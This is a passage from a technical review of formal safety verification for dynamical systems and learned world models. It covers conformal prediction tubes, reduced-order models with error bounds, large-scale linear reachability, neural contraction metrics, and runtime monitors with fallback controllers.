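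The proof assumes that prediction errors during operation are exchangeable with those in the held-out data. This assumption may fail because the planner chooses the actions. If it finds actions whose outcomes the world model overrates, it will tend to choose them, so the prediction errors may be larger than those in the held-out data. Nath and colleagues try to prevent this by collecting data from many random starts and goals and by keeping the tube inside a region that contains most of the held-out latent states. The proof also treats the dynamics near the planned path as linear.

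The robot may not be safe even if the latent state stays inside the tube, because a learned classifier determines which latent states count as safe. Nath and colleagues trained it on images that a simulator had labelled, then used conformal prediction to limit how often it accepts an image that breaks the rules. That limit holds for images like those in the held-out set. The overall guarantee therefore depends on the held-out prediction errors, the labelled images and the rules the researchers chose to include.

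In tests with 35 random starts and goals per task, the method broke no rules when steering a simulated arm or moving a rope around an obstacle. In a third task, the robot had to carry a cube without lifting it too high. It kept to the height limit 94% of the time, compared with at most 31% for planning without a tube and 0% for a latent safety filter like Nakamura's. However, 35 runs without a violation show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 8%.

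### What each guarantee covers

| Method | Dimension covered | Guarantee | States not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a tube on N held-out observations | Any | The probability of a state outside the tube is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence | States outside the tube, and any change in conditions |
| Recovering a manifold from even samples | The manifold's dimension d, with data growing exponentially in d | Every point is within ε/2 of a sample, with probability at least 1 − δ | Regions that the sampling reaches less often than assumed |
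| Original taxi proof | Two state variables and two latent variables | The aircraft stays on the runway from the verified starting cells | Pictures the generator can't make or that need latent values beyond ±0.8 |
| Taxi proof with sampled starts | The state variables and ten latent variables | At least a calculated share of starts are safe for a fixed number of steps | The remaining starts, and pictures more than ε from a generated one |
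| Learned discrete abstraction | Two to eight state variables, in 512 to 16,384 cells | A limit on the average error, too loose to be useful in the reported tests | In practice, rarely visited states |
| Latent reachability | 544 latent numbers in one model | None for the learned approximation | Outcomes the world model can't predict or the classifier can't recognise |
| Filter for unfamiliar predictions | The latent state and a measure of uncertainty | A limit on false alarms in familiar situations | Unfamiliar dangers on which the networks happen to agree |
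| Planning with calibrated errors | The full latent state | The latent state stays in the tube with probability at least 1 − δ | Situations with errors unlike the held-out ones, and unsafe states the classifier accepts |

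## Can low dimension be used without losing soundness?

Data can't rule out rare departures from a learned set, but a system's equations sometimes can. Suppose a system has a slow variable x and a fast variable y:

dx/dt = −x + y,  dy/dt = −100y + w.

The disturbance w can take any value between −1 and 1, and y starts within 0.01 of zero. If y reaches 0.01, its rate of change is −1 + w, which is never positive, so y can't go any higher. By the same argument, it can't fall below −0.01. A verifier can therefore check x alone, treating y as a disturbance between −0.01 and 0.01. If x starts at zero, it stays within 0.01 of zero. The argument covers every w in the allowed range, including values that nobody has recorded.

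If the first equation is changed to dx/dt = −x + 100y, y stays as small as before, but the disturbance to x can now be as large as 1. If w stays at 1, y settles at 0.01 and x rises towards 1. A verifier that ignored y because it is small would wrongly report that x can't reach 0.5. Sensitivity-based coordinates can reveal such a variable in data, but a proof needs a bound on its effect.

Feedback from x to y also matters. If dy/dt = −100y + x + w, adding the two equations gives d(x + y)/dt = w. A constant positive w then makes x + y grow without limit, even though y on its own still decays as fast as before.

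To drop a variable soundly, we therefore have to prove that it contracts (its deviations shrink at a known rate) and bound both the disturbance acting on it and its coupling to the variables we keep. The number of dropped variables matters less. A thousand variables like the original y need no cells, but if x responds to their sum, their bounds add up to a disturbance of 10.

### Reduced models with error bounds

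Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. Two systems are approximately bisimilar with precision ε if every move of either one has a matching move of the other, and this can continue forever with their outputs at most ε apart. In the first example above, we can compare x with a one-variable model, dz/dt = −z, that starts at the same value. The difference x − z decays at rate 1, and the term omitted from the model changes it at a rate of at most 0.01, so the difference never exceeds 0.01 and the model has precision 0.01.

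If a small model's output always stays within ε of the original system's, a verifier can enlarge the unsafe set by ε and check that the small model avoids the enlarged set. If it does, the original system avoids the unsafe set. Girard and Pappas prove the ε bound with a bisimulation function, which is never smaller than the distance between the two outputs and never increases as the systems run. For linear systems, they can find one by solving a matrix equation, without dividing the state space into cells.

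Girard and Pappas tested the method on a linear system with 100 variables. It had six unstable directions, along which deviations grow, and 94 stable ones. A six-variable model that kept only the unstable directions was too imprecise to determine whether the system was safe. Adding the four slowest-decaying stable directions gave a ten-variable model that proved it safe in about 4 seconds, compared with 51 seconds for the full system. They point out that if the system had stayed further from danger, more error would have been acceptable and six variables might have been enough. The saving is useful, but the full calculation was already feasible because it described the reachable set with geometric shapes instead of cells.

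Balanced truncation is a standard way to choose which directions of a stable linear system to keep. It gives each direction a Hankel singular value, which is large if inputs easily excite that direction and the direction strongly affects the outputs. It then discards the directions with the smallest values. The classical bound on the size of the output error, relative to the size of the input, is twice the sum of the discarded values. The size of a signal here is the square root of its square added up over time.

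An error with little total energy can still have a brief, high peak, and one peak is enough to hit an obstacle. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems*, therefore use a bound on the error at every moment. If the reduced model keeps k of n directions and the input never exceeds U, the error due to the input is at most

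2U · Σ (2j − 1)σ_j, summed from j = k + 1 to n.

They add a second term for the error due to the starting state.

In the example with coupling 100 and no feedback, the two singular values are about 0.505 and 0.0049. If the smaller one is dropped, the classical error bound is about 0.01, and the bound that holds at every moment is about 0.03. One variable is therefore enough even with the strong coupling. Because y follows w almost instantly, 100y is nearly equal to w, and the reduced model is roughly dx/dt = −x + w. This model drops y but keeps the disturbance of size 1. It can be used to prove that x stays below about 1.04 if the system starts at rest, compared with a true limit of 1.

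Tran and colleagues applied order reduction to models with between 8 and 1,006 variables. A standard verification tool failed to finish the largest model within two hours. With the model reduced to 10 variables, the whole calculation took 83 seconds, and the proved error of 3.5 was small compared with the safety limit of 45.

The bound was much less useful for a 270-variable model of the International Space Station. One output had to stay within 0.0005 of zero, but when the model was reduced to 10 variables, the theoretical error bound was 1.7. A bound computed by simulation for the part of the error due to inputs was 0.00009, which is small enough for a proof. But the researchers warn that numerical errors can make a simulated bound too small. They suggest enlarging it by an assumed percentage, and the proof then depends on that percentage being large enough.

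### Verification in a billion dimensions

Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018) verified affine systems without reducing them, in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*. An affine system has the form dx/dt = Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. Their largest example was a block of material divided into a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 points, with one variable for the temperature at each point. A small region of the block starts at a temperature between 0.9 and 1.1, the rest starts at zero, and the verifier has to find how hot the centre can get.

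The initial set has one dimension, because a single number gives the starting temperature of the heated region. The safety question also involves only one number, the temperature at the centre. Since the equations are linear and everything else starts at zero, the temperature at the centre is always proportional to the starting temperature of the heated region. One simulation with a starting temperature of 1 is therefore enough, and multiplying its result by 0.9 and 1.1 gives the full range of possible temperatures at the centre at each moment. In a nonlinear system, the outcome at 1 wouldn't determine the outcomes at 0.9 and 1.1.

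For a linear system with i uncertain starting directions and o outputs, the solution at each time is a matrix with only o × i entries, however many variables there are. Bak and colleagues can compute it with i forward simulations or o simulations of a transposed system, whichever is fewer. Each simulation is fast because A is sparse (each temperature depends directly only on neighbouring ones) and, for the block, symmetric. The simulation works in a subspace that may have thousands of dimensions, but each starting direction has its own subspace, so this is not a low-dimensional model of the whole system. The paper reports that the largest run took 13 hours in one place and about 30 in another.

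Another of their examples shows even more clearly that low intrinsic dimension isn't essential. They combined 2.7 million copies of a 28-variable helicopter model, each with eight uncertain starting values. The initial set had about 22 million dimensions, so a grid with ten bins per axis would have had about 10 to the power of 22 million cells. The calculation took only 79 minutes because the safety condition involved a single number, the average of one variable over all the helicopters.

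The method isn't fully sound as it stands. It rounds numbers in its arithmetic, and it checks safety only at separate moments, so it could miss a violation between them. Other techniques can cover the time between checks and allow for changing inputs, with some extra computation. Nonlinearity is a bigger obstacle. Bak and colleagues note that a leading method for nonlinear systems could handle only about ten variables.

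### Recent inputs as states

If the effect of a system's past fades quickly, its recent inputs can represent its state in place of coordinates. *Mode Sequences as Symbolic States in Abstractions of Incrementally Stable Switched Systems* (Le Corronc, Girard and Goessler, 2013) applies this idea to systems that switch among a finite number of modes, such as the settings of a traffic light. A switched system is incrementally stable if any two trajectories under the same sequence of modes converge. After enough steps, the most recent modes determine the state of such a system almost exactly, wherever it started.

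Each state of the abstraction is the list of the last N modes. When the controller applies a new mode, the abstraction adds it to the end of the list and drops the oldest one. With m modes there are m^N lists, and the number of coordinates n doesn't appear in this count. The error shrinks as e^(−κτN), where τ is the length of a step and κ is the rate at which trajectories converge.

Girard (2013), in *Symbolic Control of Incrementally Stable Systems*, gives results for a road with five state variables and three settings of the traffic lights:

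| Modes remembered | States in the abstraction | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,000 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 531,000 | 0.01 |
| 14 | 4.8 million | 0.001 |

Each tenfold gain in precision multiplies the number of states by nine, whereas a uniform grid over five variables would need 100,000 times as many cells. The abstraction grows about as fast as a grid over a single variable because there are only three modes and the effect of earlier states fades quickly, so the traffic settles into few distinct states. The low dimension follows from the equations and the list of modes, not from a sample of traffic.

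Sequences lose their advantage over a uniform grid if there are too many modes or the effect of past inputs fades too slowly. According to Girard, sequences need fewer states than the grid at high precision when ln m ≤ κτn. Suppose the cart's wind could take only the values −1, 0 and 1. Then ln m is ln 3, or 1.10. The offset halves at every step and n is 1, so κτn is ln 2, or 0.69, and the condition fails. The last ten gusts fix the offset to within 2 millimetres but can form 59,049 sequences, whereas a grid with the same precision needs only 1,000 cells across the band. The wind can actually take any value between −1 and 1, so a finite list of gusts would also need an extra error term to be complete.

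### How far this extends to neural networks

Neural dynamics can be hard to verify even in very few dimensions. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) considers five-variable systems whose rate of change is a continuous function made of linear pieces, as in many neural networks. It is NP-complete to decide whether a step-by-step simulation from some allowed starting state reaches a target region within a given number of steps, so probably no efficient method always works. With no time limit, the problem is undecidable, because switching between linear pieces is enough to make these systems behave like general-purpose computers. A sound verifier can still prove many of these systems safe, but it must sometimes fail to give an answer.

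Contraction is one of the properties that make a proof easier. Researchers prove it with a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance under which nearby trajectories approach each other at some minimum rate c. If a disturbance can push trajectories apart at a speed of at most b in that metric, a disturbed trajectory provably stays inside a tube of radius b/c around the undisturbed one. In the opening example, c is 100 and b is 1, so the radius is 0.01.

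*Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (April 2025) reported the first formally verified neural contraction metric for a system controlled by a neural network, a pendulum with two state variables. Less than a year later, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, reached ten state variables with a quadrotor drone model. In under ten minutes, they trained the controller and the metric together and produced a proof that covers a whole ten-dimensional region at once.

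The method calculates bounds on every entry of a matrix that describes how deviations change across the region, then checks extreme cases of that matrix. Checking every extreme case would take 2^100 checks for ten variables, but a theorem reduces this to 2^10, or 1,024. The number still grows exponentially, so thirty variables would need about a billion checks. The guarantee also applies only while the drone stays inside the region, and the method doesn't prove that a gust can't push it out. A safety proof must therefore also show that the tube fits inside the region.

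The quadrotor's equations were known, and only the controller and metric were learned. When the dynamics themselves are learned, a proof must also bound the difference between the network and the real system. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) calculates such a bound for systems with up to seven variables and treats the difference as a disturbance. Its method can also certify a small network as a substitute for a larger one. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) verifies contraction in three dimensions and transfers it from a fitted model to the true system. The transfer requires bounds on the error in the model and in its derivatives, since a small error that changes rapidly from place to place could turn contraction into expansion. Both methods require the true dynamics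 to calculate these errors.

Reed and colleagues' method does not need known equations, and they have used it to verify a 26-variable system with a neural controller. They build a finite abstraction in the latent space of an autoencoder. Because a latent state can have several successors, their model predicts a set of next states. They also restrict the encoder's design so they can soundly map safe and unsafe regions into the latent space. They use the decoder in training but not in the proof.

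The bound on the prediction error comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its uncertainty at each point. Turning that estimate into a guarantee requires assuming a limit, B, on how irregular the latent dynamics can be. A small B rules out a sudden change in behaviour between two samples. If B is correct, the proof covers rare states in the chosen domain, and their low probability alone doesn't weaken it. But the samples alone can't establish that B is correct.

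The largest recent result uses a different property, monotonicity. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certified networks of oscillators with up to 13,659 state variables and traffic networks with 1,000. In a monotone system, a state that starts at least as high as another in every variable stays at least as high. On a monotone road network, for example, extra cars at the start never lead to fewer cars later. If raising a variable can never make an unsafe state safe, proving the worst case safe also proves every lower state safe. The method accesses the system only through a simulator, and under certain conditions the number of simulator queries grows in proportion to the number of variables. As with the helicopters, the large reduction in computation doesn't depend on the states having low intrinsic dimension, but it does require knowing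 that the system is monotone.

None of these results certifies a world model that learns from camera images. In *Reduced-Order Models* (2026), Ghosh argues that researchers building such models have rediscovered the structure of older reduced models, but without the older models' most useful feature, an error bound available before a controller acts on a prediction. The older models were also limited, since they mostly used flat subspaces and needed recalibrating for each installation.

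Software errors can also make the results of a sound method unsound. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) describes a way to check reachability calculations independently. This uncovered errors in two existing programs that could have made their results unsound.

### Monitors and fallbacks

When nobody can prove that a system stays in a tube, a verifier can still prove that the system is safe inside it and rely on a monitor to detect when it leaves. Ghosh proposes that a model in a critical system should either predict the result of an action within a certified tolerance or report that it can't. An early example of a monitor is in Turk and Pentland's 1991 face-recognition system, which measured the distance from each image to a low-dimensional set of faces and rejected images that were too far away.

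A monitor that measures distance from the learned set is safe only if it raises the alarm early enough for a fallback controller to prevent an accident. Suppose the cart's monitor applies the brakes when the measured offset passes a threshold, the sensor is accurate to 5 centimetres, and the pillar is 1.8 metres from the centre line. With a threshold of 1.15 metres, the cart could be 1.2 metres out without an alarm. The next gust could carry it to 1.6 metres, which triggers the brakes. If they take one more step to stop the cart, it could reach the pillar, so the threshold has to be slightly lower than 1.15 metres.

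If the brakes take two steps, the threshold has to be below 0.35 metres, so a single moderate gust will stop the cart. If they take three, no threshold works, even with a perfect detector. One gust that triggers the alarm and three more during braking can carry the cart to 1.875 metres, even if it starts on the centre line.

For this approach to be sound, the proof must establish four things:

1. The normal controller is safe while the state is inside the tube.
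2. The monitor detects every departure within a known time, allowing for sensor error.
3. The fallback avoids danger from every state the system could be in when it takes over, under every allowed disturbance.
4. The fallback can keep the system safe until normal operation resumes, or indefinitely if it never does.

The sample-based monitors with limits on false alarms don't meet the second condition, which concerns missed departures. A monitor also fails this condition if its sensors or encoder discard the direction in which the system leaves the tube.

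High dimension can return through the third condition, because the fallback starts from states outside the low-dimensional set. Covering those states could take as many cells as filling a thick tube. Proved contraction can reduce that number, because a single variable, the distance r from the manifold, can replace all the directions that lead away from it. If dr/dt ≤ −cr + b, a verifier needs cells for only d + 1 variables. This produces more false alarms, because the proof doesn't distinguish a departure in a harmless direction from one towards the pillar. The contraction must also hold as far out as the system could be when the fallback starts. For example, a controller that corrects small tilts of an upright pendulum may be unable to recover from large ones.

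Another option is to check the fallback while the system runs. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a filter that simulates what would happen if the system took the next proposed action and the fallback took over right after. The filter surrounds the predicted path with a tube that allows for bounded disturbances, and permits the action only if the whole tube avoids failure. Otherwise the system follows the fallback that the filter approved at the previous step. The filter checks only one tube at a time instead of the whole state space, and the fallback can be a learned policy.

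The system needs a safe fallback at the start, and each tube has to end in a region where the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. Otherwise the guarantee holds only until the tube ends. The filter also needs valid bounds on the disturbance and on its prediction errors. If fresh floor wax makes the cart's steering less effective, the filter may approve an action that leads to a collision. A monitor could compare each movement with the predicted one, but in calm conditions it might not detect the change until the next strong gust.

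The cart's final safe region is easy to find because a stationary cart with its brakes on stays where it is. An aircraft in flight can't simply stop, so its fallback needs a proof that covers continued flight and landing.
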